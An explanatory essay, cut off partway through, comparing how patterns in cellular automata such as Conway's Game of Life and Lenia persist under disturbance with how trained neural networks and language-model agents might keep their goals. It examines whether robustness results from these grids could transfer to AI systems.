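# How cellular-automaton agents differ from trained neural agents, and which persistence results carry over

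## Cellular automata, trained networks and the question between them

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule at each time step. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century, and von Neumann used it to prove that a machine could build a copy of itself. Some small arrangements of cells hold their shape, travel across the grid intact, or recover after something hits them. Such an arrangement, which an observer treats as one thing, is called a pattern.

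Two groups of researchers are interested in how patterns persist. People in artificial life build lifelike systems in software, while people in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety theory, ask what an agent is. Some of these researchers hope their results bear on whether a trained AI system will keep its behaviour or goals when conditions change. To judge that hope, one needs to know what cellular automata and trained networks are, and what an argument from one to the other would have to establish.

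### The Game of Life

The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, by the mathematician John Conway. Martin Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, brought it to a wide public as a pastime for a checkerboard and a supply of counters. Each cell is either on ("live") or off ("empty") and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step:

- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live;
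- any other live cell switches off;
- an empty cell with exactly three live neighbours switches on.

All cells change at the same moment, and there is no other rule.

The simplest lasting pattern is the block, a two-by-two square of live cells. Each of the four has three live neighbours, so it stays live. No empty cell beside the square touches more than two of them, so no new cells become live. The block stays unchanged as long as no other live cells come near it.

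The glider has five live cells. After four steps the same shape reappears one cell away along a diagonal, and by repeating this it crosses the board. The shape moves because cells switch off at its back and on at its front, while each cell stays in place.

The eater, also called the fishhook, has seven live cells and stays still like the block. In 1971 Bill Gosper found that it can absorb a glider and return to its original shape. According to LifeWiki's *Eater 1*, it needs only four steps to recover. The drawing below shows one such collision, with live cells as O. The starting position comes from the online Life lexicon at *Conway’s Game of Life*, and the later steps follow from the rule.

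```
start      step 3     step 4     step 6
......OO   ......OO   ......OO   ......OO
......O.   ......O.   ......O.   ......O.
....O.O.   ....O.O.   ...OO.O.   ....O.O.
....OO..   ...OOO..   .....O..   ....OO..
........   .OOO....   .O......   ........
OOO.....   ..OO....   ...O....   ........
..O.....   .O......   ..O.....   ........
.O......   ........   ........   ........
```

At step 4 the eater has lost the left-hand cell of its bottom row. The empty cell happens to have exactly three live neighbours, two in the eater and one left over from the collision, so it becomes live again at step 5. By step 6 the last debris has gone.

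The eater's recovery depends on the glider's debris, although people say that the eater repairs itself. If the same cell is removed by hand from an eater that nothing has hit, the gap has only two live neighbours and stays empty, the cell above it dies because it has too few live neighbours, and the whole eater vanishes within six steps.

Gardner reported that Gosper and Conway had independently shown that Life can, in principle, carry out any calculation, using streams of gliders as the pulses of a computer. A large enough Life grid could therefore run a trained neural network, though extremely slowly. Because the two don't differ in what they can compute in principle, the comparison with AI concerns the patterns people have actually studied, nearly all of which are far simpler than a computer.

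### Lenia

Many of the more recent persistence results come from Lenia, a family of cellular automata in which a cell can hold any value from 0 to 1. Chan (2019), in *Lenia*, introduced it and catalogued more than 400 "species" of soft, often mobile patterns, which people usually call creatures. One line gives the update:

$$A^{t+\Delta t}(x) = \Big[\,A^{t}(x) + \Delta t \; G\big((K * A^{t})(x)\big)\Big]_0^1$$

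In words, new state = clip(old state + step size × growth(kernel convolved with state)). It reads most easily from the inside out.

The kernel *K* is a small table of weights, typically highest on a ring around the cell. Convolving the kernel with the state means multiplying each nearby cell's value by its weight and adding up the results. Because the weights sum to one, this gives a weighted average of the cell's surroundings.

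The growth function *G* turns that average into a number between −1 and 1. It reaches 1 at a preferred value μ and falls away on both sides. One of Chan's versions is

$$G(u) = 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(u-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) - 1,$$

where σ sets how choosy the function is. With μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.03, growth is positive only where the average lies between about 0.265 and 0.335. A cell with too little around it fades, and so does a cell with too much, much as in Life.

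The step size Δt sets how much of the growth each step adds; at 0.1, no cell can change by more than a tenth. The clip, written as the square bracket with 0 and 1, sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. This keeps empty space at 0 instead of letting it sink to ever lower negative values, so a creature has an empty background to move through.

### Trained networks and the agents built on them

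A neural network also consists of many simple units that add up weighted values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes units called neurons arranged in layers, each of which passes its results to the next. A typical neuron multiplies the values it receives by a set of weights, adds them up and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The network keeps these weights after training, and the temporary values it computes for a given input are called activations.

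So far this is not very different from a Lenia cell, which also takes a weighted sum and bends it through a curve. But Lenia applies one kernel everywhere, and a person wrote down its form. A large network has billions of separate weights, and nobody chose any of them individually. (A hybrid exists, the neural cellular automaton, whose local rule is itself a small trained network.)

Training sets a network's weights. It runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error, then repeats this with more examples an enormous number of times. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text from a large, varied collection. Post-training follows, and may use examples of the wanted behaviour or reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others.

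Deployment means making a trained network available for use. In ordinary use, the network's weights stay fixed and only its activations change from one input to the next, though developers keep adjusting many deployed systems. This loosely resembles a cellular automaton, in which a fixed rule acts on a changing state.

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with software, called scaffolding, that runs a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far. The model produces text, which may include a request to search the web, run a program or edit a file. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record, and runs the model again on the longer record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that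 can make plans to achieve goals, work through tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight.

An agent of this kind therefore consists of weights, activations, an accumulating record and the surrounding software. The question of whether "it" will keep its goal could be about a change in any of these.

### Why look at grids at all

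In most AI research, researchers decide in advance where the agent stops and the world begins. Reinforcement learning builds this boundary in, since the agent receives observations and rewards and sends back actions. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such agents "dualistic". Their example is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He receives only what is on the screen and acts only through the controller, and he can treat himself as indivisible because nothing in the game can alter him. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts, has no well-defined input and output channels, and can be changed, including by herself. They argue that the best theories of rational agency describe Alexei, while an agent in the real world is in Emmy's position.

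A pattern in Life is in a position similar to Emmy's. A glider is made of the same cells as the debris it runs into, and both follow the same rule. *Intention to explore the role of discretization in the emergence of self-organization* (2022) contrasts this with reinforcement learning and gives the difference as a reason to study how agency might emerge in simulated worlds. The boundary between agent and environment then has to be explained. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) asks whether there are environments in which part of the grid could organise itself into a body that senses and reacts. The usual approach takes the agent and its body as given and trains the "brain".

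A glider is only partly like Emmy, because it does not reason. Emmy reasons about herself and her world, which is the source of most of the puzzles in *Embedded Agency*. A language-model agent is not a pure case of Emmy either, because its scaffolding provides a human-designed channel for text in both directions. How much this channel isolates the model depends on its tools. For example, an agent that can edit its stored notes can influence what it later reads.

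The other attraction is that everything in a grid can be inspected. The rule fits in a few lines, and the state is visible. Anyone can return to the same starting position, change one cell and run it again, which is how the odd fact about the eater was discovered. Lack of access is only part of the difficulty with trained networks. Whoever holds the weights can read all of them, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that the inner workings of these models remain poorly understood.

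Even with full visibility, though, a pattern's outcome can be hard to predict. The R pentomino, a five-cell pattern in Life, takes 1,103 steps to settle down. When Gardner first wrote about the game, Conway had followed the pattern for 460 steps and still could not tell how it would end.

### The transfer claim

Suppose, then, that someone shows that a pattern withstands a certain kind of damage, and concludes that trained AI systems will withstand something comparable, or at least are likelier to. That is a transfer claim. It rests on four premises:

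1. The pattern persists under a certain set of disturbances.
2. It does so because of some mechanism.
3. Trained agents have that mechanism or an equivalent.
4. The disturbances that agents meet in use resemble the ones tested.

The list is an ordinary argument from analogy. Paul Bartha's account, one of those surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), sets two requirements for a good analogy. First, within the familiar case, there must be a clear connection between the features it shares with the new case and the further feature one wants to infer. Second, there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference preventing it. Premises 1 and 2 supply the connection, and a critical difference would show up in premises 3 and 4.

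Premise 1 holds for the eater, but only for certain objects arriving along certain paths. *Play John Conway's Game of Life* lists two small spaceships (moving patterns, like the glider) that the eater can absorb and a heavier one that it cannot. The size of a disturbance is also a poor guide to whether a pattern survives it. Gardner describes an endless field of blocks to which a single live cell is added. Depending on the cell's position, the field either removes it and repairs itself in two steps or begins a collapse that spreads in all directions. The word "persists" therefore has no meaning unless we specify what stays the same and under which disturbances.

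For premise 2, the drawing shows that the mechanism is a coincidence of neighbour counts. Premise 3 would then require a trained agent to have something that restores a lost part from whatever surrounds it, including debris. The description of a network above neither suggests this nor rules it out. Premise 4 would require unfamiliar users, tools and tasks to be like gliders on a collision course in the relevant respects. A transfer claim from the eater to a language-model agent therefore looks hopeless. Other patterns may support such a claim better, and weaker claims would require less.

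People have drawn good analogies without knowing any mechanism, so one could object that premise 2 demands too much. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its colour, its crooked path and its passage through metals. He inferred that pointed rods would attract lightning too, though he knew of no cause linking this property to the other twelve. The example is fair, but Franklin had a long list of matching properties, which we so far lack for patterns and trained agents, and he concluded that someone should do the experiment. A transfer claim without a mechanism can still be a reason to run a test on trained networks, though it is a weak reason to expect a particular result.

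The two kinds of system differ in a great many ways, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, not every difference makes the conclusion of an analogy less probable. A difference counts against a transfer claim only if it breaks one of the four premises.

Cells in Life are either on or off, while activations in a network take graded values, but this difference does not by itself break any premise. On/off cells and graded cells can follow the same form of update, and lasting patterns occur with both. Chan shows that Life is a special case of Lenia, whose cells are in general graded. In this special case, the step size is 1, and the kernel gives each of the eight neighbours a weight of 1 and the cell itself a weight of ½, for a total of 8.5. An empty cell with three live neighbours then has an average of 3/8.5, or about 0.35. A live cell has an average of 2.5/8.5 (about 0.29)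 with two live neighbours and 3.5/8.5 (about 0.41) with three. Growth is +1 between 0.28 and 0.42 and −1 everywhere else, so only cells in these three cases end up live, which matches the Life rule.

Graded values could still break premise 3 for a claim that relies on exact recovery. The eater returns to exactly the same pattern in a world where each cell is either on or off. A graded system can come back almost right and carry the small error forward.

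## What it means to persist

A thing persists when a specified property of it stays the same under a specified set of disturbances. People can easily have one property in mind for a glider and another for an AI system without noticing.

In this comparison, a thing can persist in its form, behaviour or goal. Form is the arrangement of its parts, and behaviour is what it does in a given situation. A goal persists if the thing keeps pursuing the same outcome even when it, its inputs or its circumstances change.

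An agent can persist in one respect and not in another. Debris sometimes turns a glider onto a different diagonal without breaking it up, so the glider keeps its form but not its course. A driver who finds a bridge closed and takes another road changes behaviour to keep the same goal.

### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines optimizing systems broadly enough to include trees and robots. Such a system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues towards those targets if something perturbs it on the way. A ball rolling in a valley qualifies because it still ends up at the bottom if someone pushes it. A satellite does not, because a nudge leaves it in a new orbit with no tendency to return to the old one.

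A bottle cap fails for a different reason. It keeps water molecules inside a bottle, but the configurations it starts from are the same ones it ends in, so it never has to return from outside that set. If a molecule escapes, the cap doesn't bring it back.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, the same downhill method that trains neural networks. The program holds an estimate *x* and keeps applying

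$$x \leftarrow x - 0.001 \cdot 4x(x^2-2),$$

which reduces the error (*x*² − 2)². Someone can overwrite *x* while the program is running, and it will still arrive at the right answer. Flint gives the basin as every number the computer can represent, but that is too generous. If the new value is −1, the program settles on minus the square root of two. If it is 30, each step overshoots by more than the last and the program never settles. A handful of successful recoveries would not have revealed either edge of the basin.

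Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. A barrier on the slope would stop a ball rolling on its own, but a capable robot can lift the ball over it. The robot also adds new ways to fail. A cut wire can leave it inert, and a flipped sign in its code can make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. The flipped sign reverses the robot's goal but leaves its skill and almost all of its form intact.

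Whether something counts as an optimizing system can depend on which target someone chooses. Flint says that billiard balls on a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. That is right if the target is a particular arrangement of balls. But if the target is that all the balls are at rest, they meet it after almost any shot, and the states that meet it are a tiny fraction of the balls' possible positions and velocities.

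### Exact definitions for the Game of Life

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, two AI safety researchers, turned Flint's idea into definitions for the Game of Life. They call a state of the entire infinite grid a "pattern". An agent *p* is a pattern with finitely many live cells. Its environment, which they call a context *c*, is also a pattern. A mask *m* marks the cells that the agent will fill. By default, these are the agent's live cells and a one-cell margin around them.

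Instantiation puts the agent into the context:

$$c(p)(x) = \begin{cases} p(x) & \text{if } m(x) \text{ is true} \\ c(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In words, the combined grid matches the agent inside the mask and the context everywhere else. Life's rule then runs from there. A property *P* is a set of grid states, and a run achieves *P* if it is in that set at some step. The definition of robustness follows:

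*p* is robust for *P* within *C* if, for every context *c* in the set *C*, the run that starts from *c*(*p*) achieves *P*.

The basin of attraction is the largest set *C* for which this holds. Disturbances are on the board from the start, so a glider that will hit the agent in fifty steps is part of the context. Krakovna and Kumar also define a stronger condition, in which the run enters *P* and never leaves. Persistence needs the stronger condition, since a run could otherwise enter *P* for a single step and then leave. The two conditions are equivalent when Life's rule never leads out of *P*.

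They count the eater as an optimizing system for the property "the eater is alone on the board", in contexts where gliders are heading towards it. Their first version allowed any spaceship, but they restricted it to gliders after a reader objected. Even a glider has to come in along the right path for the eater to absorb it.

The glider gets a "no" because, like the satellite, it does not recover its old course after a collision redirects it. The block, the counterpart of the bottle cap, also gets a "no".

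How well the block persists depends heavily on the kind of disturbance. It recovers from the loss of any one of its four cells, because the gap has three live neighbours and the rule fills it at the next step. The eater vanishes after losing a single cell from its bottom row. However, one live cell placed against the block's side wipes out everything within four steps. The default mask hides the block's advantage over the eater because it always places the agent on the board whole, so every disturbance has to come from outside.

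Every pattern is robust for some property, so the definition of robustness does not by itself separate robust patterns from the rest. A block is robust for the property "there is a block" if the only context considered is the empty board. Every pattern is robust in every context for the property that contains all grid states. An optimizing system must be robust across a large set of contexts *C* for a property *P* that is a small set of grid states, but Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure the size of either set.

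Their empty-board example shows how easily persistence becomes trivial. They first listed the empty board as an optimizing system because a few scattered live cells die out and leave it empty again. Then they noticed that the same argument would make every finite pattern qualify. For instance, if two live cells are added far from a lone block, they die at the next step, leaving only the block. They therefore withdrew the empty board as an example.

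The board does return to its earlier state in these cases, but the block doesn't cause this, because Life's rule removes isolated cells everywhere. By contrast, the gliders would have flown on forever without the eater. A test of persistence must therefore compare what happened with what would have happened anyway. Similarly, if an AI agent finishes its task after someone edits a file that it never opens, the result doesn't show how firmly the agent holds to the task.

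If we instead accept the odd result and say that every finite pattern optimizes a little, since the board as a whole does recover, then calling the eater an optimizer no longer distinguishes it from other finite patterns.

The definitions also show why goals are harder to identify than behaviour. Krakovna and Kumar link the properties for which a pattern is robust with its possible "behavioural objectives", the goals it appears to have based on what it does in a given set of situations. Several objectives usually fit the same behaviour. When the eater absorbs a glider, the outcome fits both "the eater is alone on the board" and "at most seven cells are live", because the eater has exactly seven live cells. Only a different kind of context could distinguish these goals, such as a collision that destroys everything, which would satisfy only the second. Likewise, an AI system's goal could remain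 uncertain even if the system behaved consistently in every situation tested.

### What an entity can survive

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela approached persistence by studying living cells. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its processes keep regenerating the parts and relations they depend on. A system's organisation is the set of relations that make it the kind of thing it is, while its structure is the parts and relations it has at a given moment. The system can persist through large changes in structure as long as its organisation stays the same.

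An entity's cognitive domain is the set of all interactions it can undergo without losing its organisation. The word "cognitive" is misleading, because an entity doesn't need to think to have such a domain, and both a bacterium and a glider have one.

Unlike a basin of attraction, a cognitive domain does not require the entity to return to anything. If debris turns a glider onto a new diagonal, the glider has survived even if it never regains its old course. The same patterns therefore get different results under the two accounts. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports the cognitive scientist Randall Beer's finding that a block, a glider and a blinker (a row of three live cells that flips between horizontal and vertical) all meet Maturana and Varela's conditions for autopoiesis. This doesn't contradict Krakovna and Kumar's "no" for the block and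 the glider, because they asked whether the pattern gets back to a target, while Beer asked whether it keeps producing itself.

To say whether a glider is still there, one has to decide which cells belong to it. Beer counts 22 cells, the five live ones and the 17 dead ones around them. He includes the dead cells because a live cell's next state depends on all eight of its neighbours, so the five live cells will continue as a glider only if the right cells around them are dead. *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* (McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer, 2026) compares this dead layer to a membrane.

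Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, work out what holds the 22 cells together. They define a process as a small configuration that switches a cell on, switches it off or leaves it unchanged, and then trace which processes make which others possible. This gives a network of 352 processes with 5,912 links. Thirty-two of the processes produce only "waste" that the glider sheds as it moves. From this network they derive every immediate environment that a glider can survive, a small minority of the possible ones.

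Krakovna and Kumar's default mask for a glider covers the same 22 cells, but an observer has drawn the boundary in both cases. Life's rule is the same for every cell, whether or not the cell is part of a glider. The mask also applies only at the moment of instantiation and does not move with the glider.

Beer and colleagues acknowledge that their result partly depends on the observer. They count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation, however briefly. If they counted it as surviving whenever it reassembled immediately afterwards, the limits of its survival would be different. For example, when a glider hits an eater, the eater loses a cell at step 4 and regains it at step 5. Under the strict criterion, one eater has ceased to exist and another has formed, while under the lenient one, the same cell changes count as a single eater recovering.

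Agreeing on a glider's boundary does not determine which glider is which over time. Biehl, in *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, describes a grid with two gliders, where in seventeen steps the top-left one will have the same shape and position that the other has now. A question about the current state of "the" glider could therefore refer to either one, and only the grid's history can determine which is meant.

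People draw such lines around AI systems too, such as when they decide whether an agent with a new tool or an updated model is the same agent. McShaffrey and colleagues call the limits of survival extrinsic when a modeller imposes them, and intrinsic when they come from the processes that keep the thing going. Once an observer has settled what counts as a glider, the glider's limits are intrinsic. The limits on an AI system's goals are extrinsic, because somebody has to decide which outcomes count as the same goal, and the network doesn't break down when it goes outside those limits.

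### Remade patterns and stored weights

The rule has to remake a glider at every step. After twelve steps, the glider occupies a three-by-three square that shares no cell with the one it started in. Even a block, which appears static, persists only because the rule keeps producing the same states for its cells.

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, use the glider to analyse this dependence on constant upkeep, which they call precariousness. They distinguish three kinds of fragility:

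- **Systemic fragility** concerns the whole. As Beer and colleagues explain it, a thing is systemically precarious if it emerges from some underlying material and can decay back into it. A broken glider leaves ordinary cells behind.
- **Processual fragility** concerns the processes inside the thing, which run down without one another's support. New cells come on at the front of a glider only because the rest of it has put the right neighbours in place.
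- **Thermodynamic fragility** comes from the need for a supply of energy and materials. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* uses the example of a candle flame, which lasts only while it stays hot enough to burn. The flame helps to keep itself going by vaporising wax and drawing in fresh oxygen.

Beer and Di Paolo argue that each kind of persistence depends on which aspects of a system are hardwired into its definition and which are emergent. The emergent aspects can break down without upkeep. In the standard Game of Life, the cells and the rule are hardwired, so a glider needs no energy source for the next update, but it does have to maintain its own arrangement.

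A trained network's weights are on the hardwired side, since they stay the same even if the network is switched off for a year. Computers do need some upkeep, and Biehl mentions their error correction as a form of self-maintenance, but the hardware and its software do this work, not the network's own calculations. Much like Flint's bottle cap, the stored weights stay where they are, and if someone changes one of them, the network has no tendency to change it back.

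A trained network's behaviour or goal may fail to persist even if every weight stays the same, because its output also depends on its input. A network that recognises faces in a single pass is not an optimizing system in Flint's sense, but an agent that acts, sees the result and acts again could be one.

This difference makes the third premise of some transfer claims false, namely that trained agents have the same mechanism as the pattern or an equivalent one. For example, an AI system's weights do last, but not for the reason someone might give for a glider, that its processes keep regenerating one another. We can also infer little about the system's goals from the fact that its weights last. This objection doesn't apply to claims about other mechanisms, such as the correction of errors on the way to a target.

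Gliders and AI agents also fail differently. A glider that fails to persist leaves debris or an empty board, but an AI agent whose goal fails to persist may be just as capable as before and pursue something else, like the robot with the flipped sign. We can't estimate how likely this is from an experiment that counts only how often patterns break up.

An agent is arguably more than its weights. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so they hold no trace of a task that a user set an hour ago. The task survives only in the record that the scaffolding feeds back to the model. If the scaffolding drops an instruction when it shortens a long record, or the model writes itself a slightly wrong note, the model works from the altered record from then on. Retraining also changes the weights, so a goal that earlier training produced persists only if it survives that change.

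The reply is partly right, because the third premise does hold for the record, where the agent's earlier output helps determine whether its task continues. But the likeness is limited, since software copies text exactly unless something edits it, while a glider has no stored copy to fall back on. In retraining, developers usually choose the data and the objective, so whether a goal survives depends largely on them and much less on any upkeep by the agent.

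A trained system can also be precarious. In a neural cellular automaton, training fixes the weights of the local rule, but the pattern that the rule grows still needs constant upkeep. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* finds that an undamaged pattern of this kind keeps moving through recurring states, and that suppressing its small ongoing updates makes it recover less well from damage. A language-model agent has a similar division between its weights and its record, so results about how patterns maintain themselves are more likely to apply to the record than to the weights.

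## How much damage hand-built patterns withstand

Nearly all the patterns discussed so far are hand-built, meaning that a person designed them or picked them out. In the Game of Life, such patterns largely deserve their reputation for fragility, although their fragility varies enormously with the kind of damage. In some other cellular automata, the reputation is wrong.

### One cell at a time

The block is small enough to test completely by hand. If any one of its four cells is removed, that cell grows back, but a single extra cell against its side destroys the block. In the drawing below, the extra cell is immediately to the right of the block's top row.

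```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
...      .O.      .O.      .O.      ...
OOO      O.O      O.O      .O.      ...
OO.      O.O      ...      ...      ...
```

At step 1, the added cell gives the two nearest cells of the block a fourth live neighbour, so both die. Two empty cells now have exactly three live neighbours and switch on, which leaves an arch of five cells. The cells at the ends of the arch have one live neighbour each and die at step 2. At step 3, the lower two of the remaining three cells die, and the empty cell between them switches on. The last two cells have one live neighbour each, so they die at step 4 and leave the board empty.

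There are eight positions like this one around the block. If the extra cell touches the block only at a corner, the result is a boat, a stable five-cell pattern. An extra cell two squares away dies at once, but it can still damage the block by helping to switch on an empty cell between them. In eight of those positions the block becomes a beehive (a stable ring of six cells), and in another eight it follows the sequence in the drawing one step late. A cell farther away has no effect.

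That makes 36 cells that might affect the block. Flipping one of them leads to an empty board in 16 cases, a beehive in eight and a boat in four. The block survives the other eight flips: four that remove one of its own cells, and four at the far corners that never affect it.

Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025), in *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, turned this kind of count into a model. Any cell may flip spontaneously at any step, but with a probability so low that the board always settles before the next flip. The board then jumps from one settled pattern to another, and the chance of each jump depends only on the current pattern, which makes the model a Markov process. If *y* lists the probabilities of the various patterns, then

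$$\frac{dy}{dt} = M y,$$

where each off-diagonal entry of the matrix *M* is the number of cells whose flip turns one given pattern into another. The diagonal entries are negative and hold each pattern's total decay rate, the number of single flips that turn it into anything else. For the block this is 28, which matches the count above.

Vidunas and Vaicekauskas worked out the rates for nine patterns that together make up about 99% of the separate objects left when a random board settles. The last two columns of the table, which follow from the patterns' shapes, give the number of cells within two squares of a live cell and the share of those cells whose flip changes the pattern. Flipping a cell farther away cannot affect the pattern.

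| Pattern | Live cells | Decay rate | Cells close enough to matter | Share that change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tub | 4 | 25 | 45 | 56% |
| Blinker | 3 | 25 | 35 | 71% |
| Block | 4 | 28 | 36 | 78% |
| Glider | 5 | 32 | 46 | 70% |
| Boat | 5 | 33 | 46 | 72% |
| Beehive | 6 | 38 | 52 | 73% |
| Ship | 6 | 41 | 47 | 87% |
| Loaf | 7 | 43 | 58 | 74% |
| Pond | 8 | 52 | 60 | 87% |

The pond decays almost twice as fast as the block, mostly because it has more cells to hit. If each cell has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping per step, a block lasts about 36,000 steps on average and a pond about 19,000.

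A change can turn one pattern into another instead of destroying it. A tub becomes a boat in 16 of its 25 cases, and a beehive can become a pond. In the model's basic version, however, about 64% of eventual exits from this group of nine patterns lead to other, often more complicated patterns, and the other 36% lead to an empty board.

Vidunas and Vaicekauskas asked whether any pattern could last forever under this treatment. They call a set of non-empty patterns immortal if its members decay only into one another. Such a set would give *M* an additional zero eigenvalue, corresponding to a component of the solution that doesn't fade with time. They searched for one on toruses (square grids whose opposite edges join up) from 5×5 to 10×10 cells, following every pattern that successive flips can produce from a block, and found that only the empty board lasted.

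This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a self-repairing pattern won't fit on a 10×10 grid if it needs machinery to detect damage and rebuild itself.

### A glider in a crowd

Randall Beer put the glider through a much harsher test. Apart from rotations and reflections, a glider alternates between two shapes, the wedge and the rocket. For each shape, Beer took the 24 cells immediately surrounding the glider's 22 and tried all 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) combinations of live and empty cells in them. He counted the glider as surviving if its next state was also a glider, even one that pointed in a new direction. By this standard, 99.57% of the combinations destroyed the wedge and 99.87% destroyed the rocket.

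These figures are exact, but they describe a very crowded neighbourhood. Counting every combination once is equivalent to making each of the 24 cells live with probability one half, so the glider has 12 live cells around it on average. Only 301 of the combinations, less than one in 50,000, contain two live cells or fewer, so light disturbances have almost no influence on the result.

When exactly one of the 24 cells is live, the glider survives more than half of the possible disturbances, compared with less than half a percent of the combinations in Beer's full test. Under Life's rule, the lone cell dies at the next step, and it has an effect only if an empty cell next to it already has two or three live neighbours in the glider. For one of the glider's shapes, 13 of the 24 positions have no effect, and for the other, 14 have none.

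Each number measures a glider's robustness only under a particular perturbation distribution, which specifies which disturbances occur and how often. Using Beer's figure as evidence that gliders rarely survive contact with anything assumes that half the cells around a glider are usually live.

### The search for a tough pattern

Beer tested one pattern against every kind of damage. In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) instead tested a large number of self-maintaining patterns against a few kinds, adding or removing one or two live cells. They then measured whether the result was identical to the original pattern, whether it had grown, and how much the two overlapped.

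Resilience was rare. Patterns with about half their cells live tended to be more resilient, while symmetry made no difference. Most disturbed patterns settled within two steps. Still lifes, which are patterns that don't change from step to step, rarely ranked high on more than one measure, and none was the most resilient to more than one kind of damage. The block, for example, recovers from the deletion of any one cell but fails after most nearby additions.

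Life enthusiasts often ask a tougher question, whether at least one attack of a certain kind destroys the pattern. LifeWiki's *Glider destruction* reports that a single well-aimed glider can clear away all but four of the still lifes with 11 or fewer live cells, and that two gliders are enough for those four. In the forum thread *Unproven conjectures*, PK22 (2025) used a computer search to extend the two-glider result to every still life of up to 21 cells that doesn't divide into separately stable parts. PK22 also proposed an 80-cell still life that looked nearly proof against two gliders, but about a month later another forum member, vilc, posted a pair of gliders that destroys it.

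We can infer little from a result like this about how long a still life would last among gliders arriving at random, because a single fatal path counts as a failure. The result matters more when something might be searching for that path.

In reply to Krakovna and Kumar's definitions, Oscar Cunningham wrote that changing almost anything in a Life pattern makes the whole pattern break up violently, leaving the usual small still lifes and oscillators and a few escaping gliders. Riley, who searches for new oscillators, similarly told Quanta Magazine, in *Math's Game of Life Reveals Long-Sought Repeating Patterns* (2024), that patterns with one dot out of place "usually just explode". Riley's program Barrister searches for still lifes that can take part in a reaction and then recover, but few of these still lifes survive when another program pairs them with active patterns.

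Cunningham's exceptions are all limited in some way:

- A pattern called Eater 2 absorbs gliders along four neighbouring paths, where an ordinary eater needs the glider to be on the right one.
- Several copies of another pattern, the Highway Robber, can form a slanting wall that absorbs gliders arriving from one direction. The wall fails if two of them follow the same path too closely.
- A glider is safe from anything behind it, because no pattern can spread through empty space faster than a glider travels.

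Cunningham also sketched how a pattern might survive any single glider. Its outer wall would always collapse in the same way, wherever the glider struck, and the collapse would trigger machinery inside to build a new wall. If the collapse varied with the point of impact, the machinery would have to deal with different debris each time. He expected repairs to be so slow that a second glider could destroy the pattern even if it arrived a million steps later.

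Nobody appears to have built such a pattern. LifeWiki's *Problem*, a list of solved and unsolved questions about Life, still marks the single-glider question as open. It also marks as open Conway's 1972 question of whether there is a finite pattern whose central cell never changes, no matter what is outside the pattern.

Cunningham listed as a third open question whether any pattern recovers no matter which single cell is flipped. LifeWiki's list doesn't include this question by name. It is almost the same as asking whether an immortal pattern exists in Vidunas and Vaicekauskas's model, except that they also accept a shifted or reflected copy as a recovery. In 2025 they still called the existence of immortal patterns the "foremost challenge" of their version of Life.

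The evidence suggests that small Life patterns usually fail under small changes. Nobody has found one that withstands them all, but these tests don't settle whether Life's rule makes such a pattern impossible.

### Tougher rules

Some of the fragility comes from Life's rule. A pattern in rule 77, a much simpler one-dimensional automaton, can fully repair most single flips. Each cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. *Formation of morphogenetic patterns in cellular automata* (2020) examines a row of alternating 0s and 1s under this rule. The row recovers in one step from any single flip, except one next to the end of the alternating stretch. A 1 that flips to 0 becomes the middle of three 0s, and the rule turns it back to 1 while its neighbours keep their values. A 0 that flips to 1 is restored in the same way.

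Rule 77 protects a texture that can fill the whole row. *Computation with competing patterns in Life-like automaton* (Martínez, Adamatzky and colleagues, 2011) describes a compact pattern on a two-dimensional grid, which allows a closer comparison with Life. Under the rule they studied, an empty cell switches on if it has exactly two live neighbours, and a live cell stays on if it has two to five. Small disturbances tend to grow explosively under this rule, but it also has a 6×6 still life that, according to Martínez and colleagues, no perturbation can destroy, including a collision with a glider. In their simulations, rows of these still lifes contain explosions that start inside them and keep out those that start outside. They used such rows as channel walls to build working logic circuits.

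Those demonstrations cover attacks from outside and don't prove that the patterns survive every possible attack. Still, they suggest that fragility isn't a general property of patterns in cellular automata. Changing two numbers in the rule can produce very tough objects, even when the grid as a whole is chaotic.

### Toom's rule

The strongest results concern rules that people designed to remove errors. Suppose every cell in a grid should hold 0, and faults turn a few of them to 1. If each cell takes the majority value among itself and its four nearest neighbours, isolated errors disappear. But a two-by-two square of 1s stays forever, because each of its cells has two neighbours that also hold 1, which makes three 1s against two 0s.

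The mathematician Andrei Toom found a better arrangement. In his north-east-centre rule, each cell takes the majority value among itself, the cell to its north and the cell to its east:

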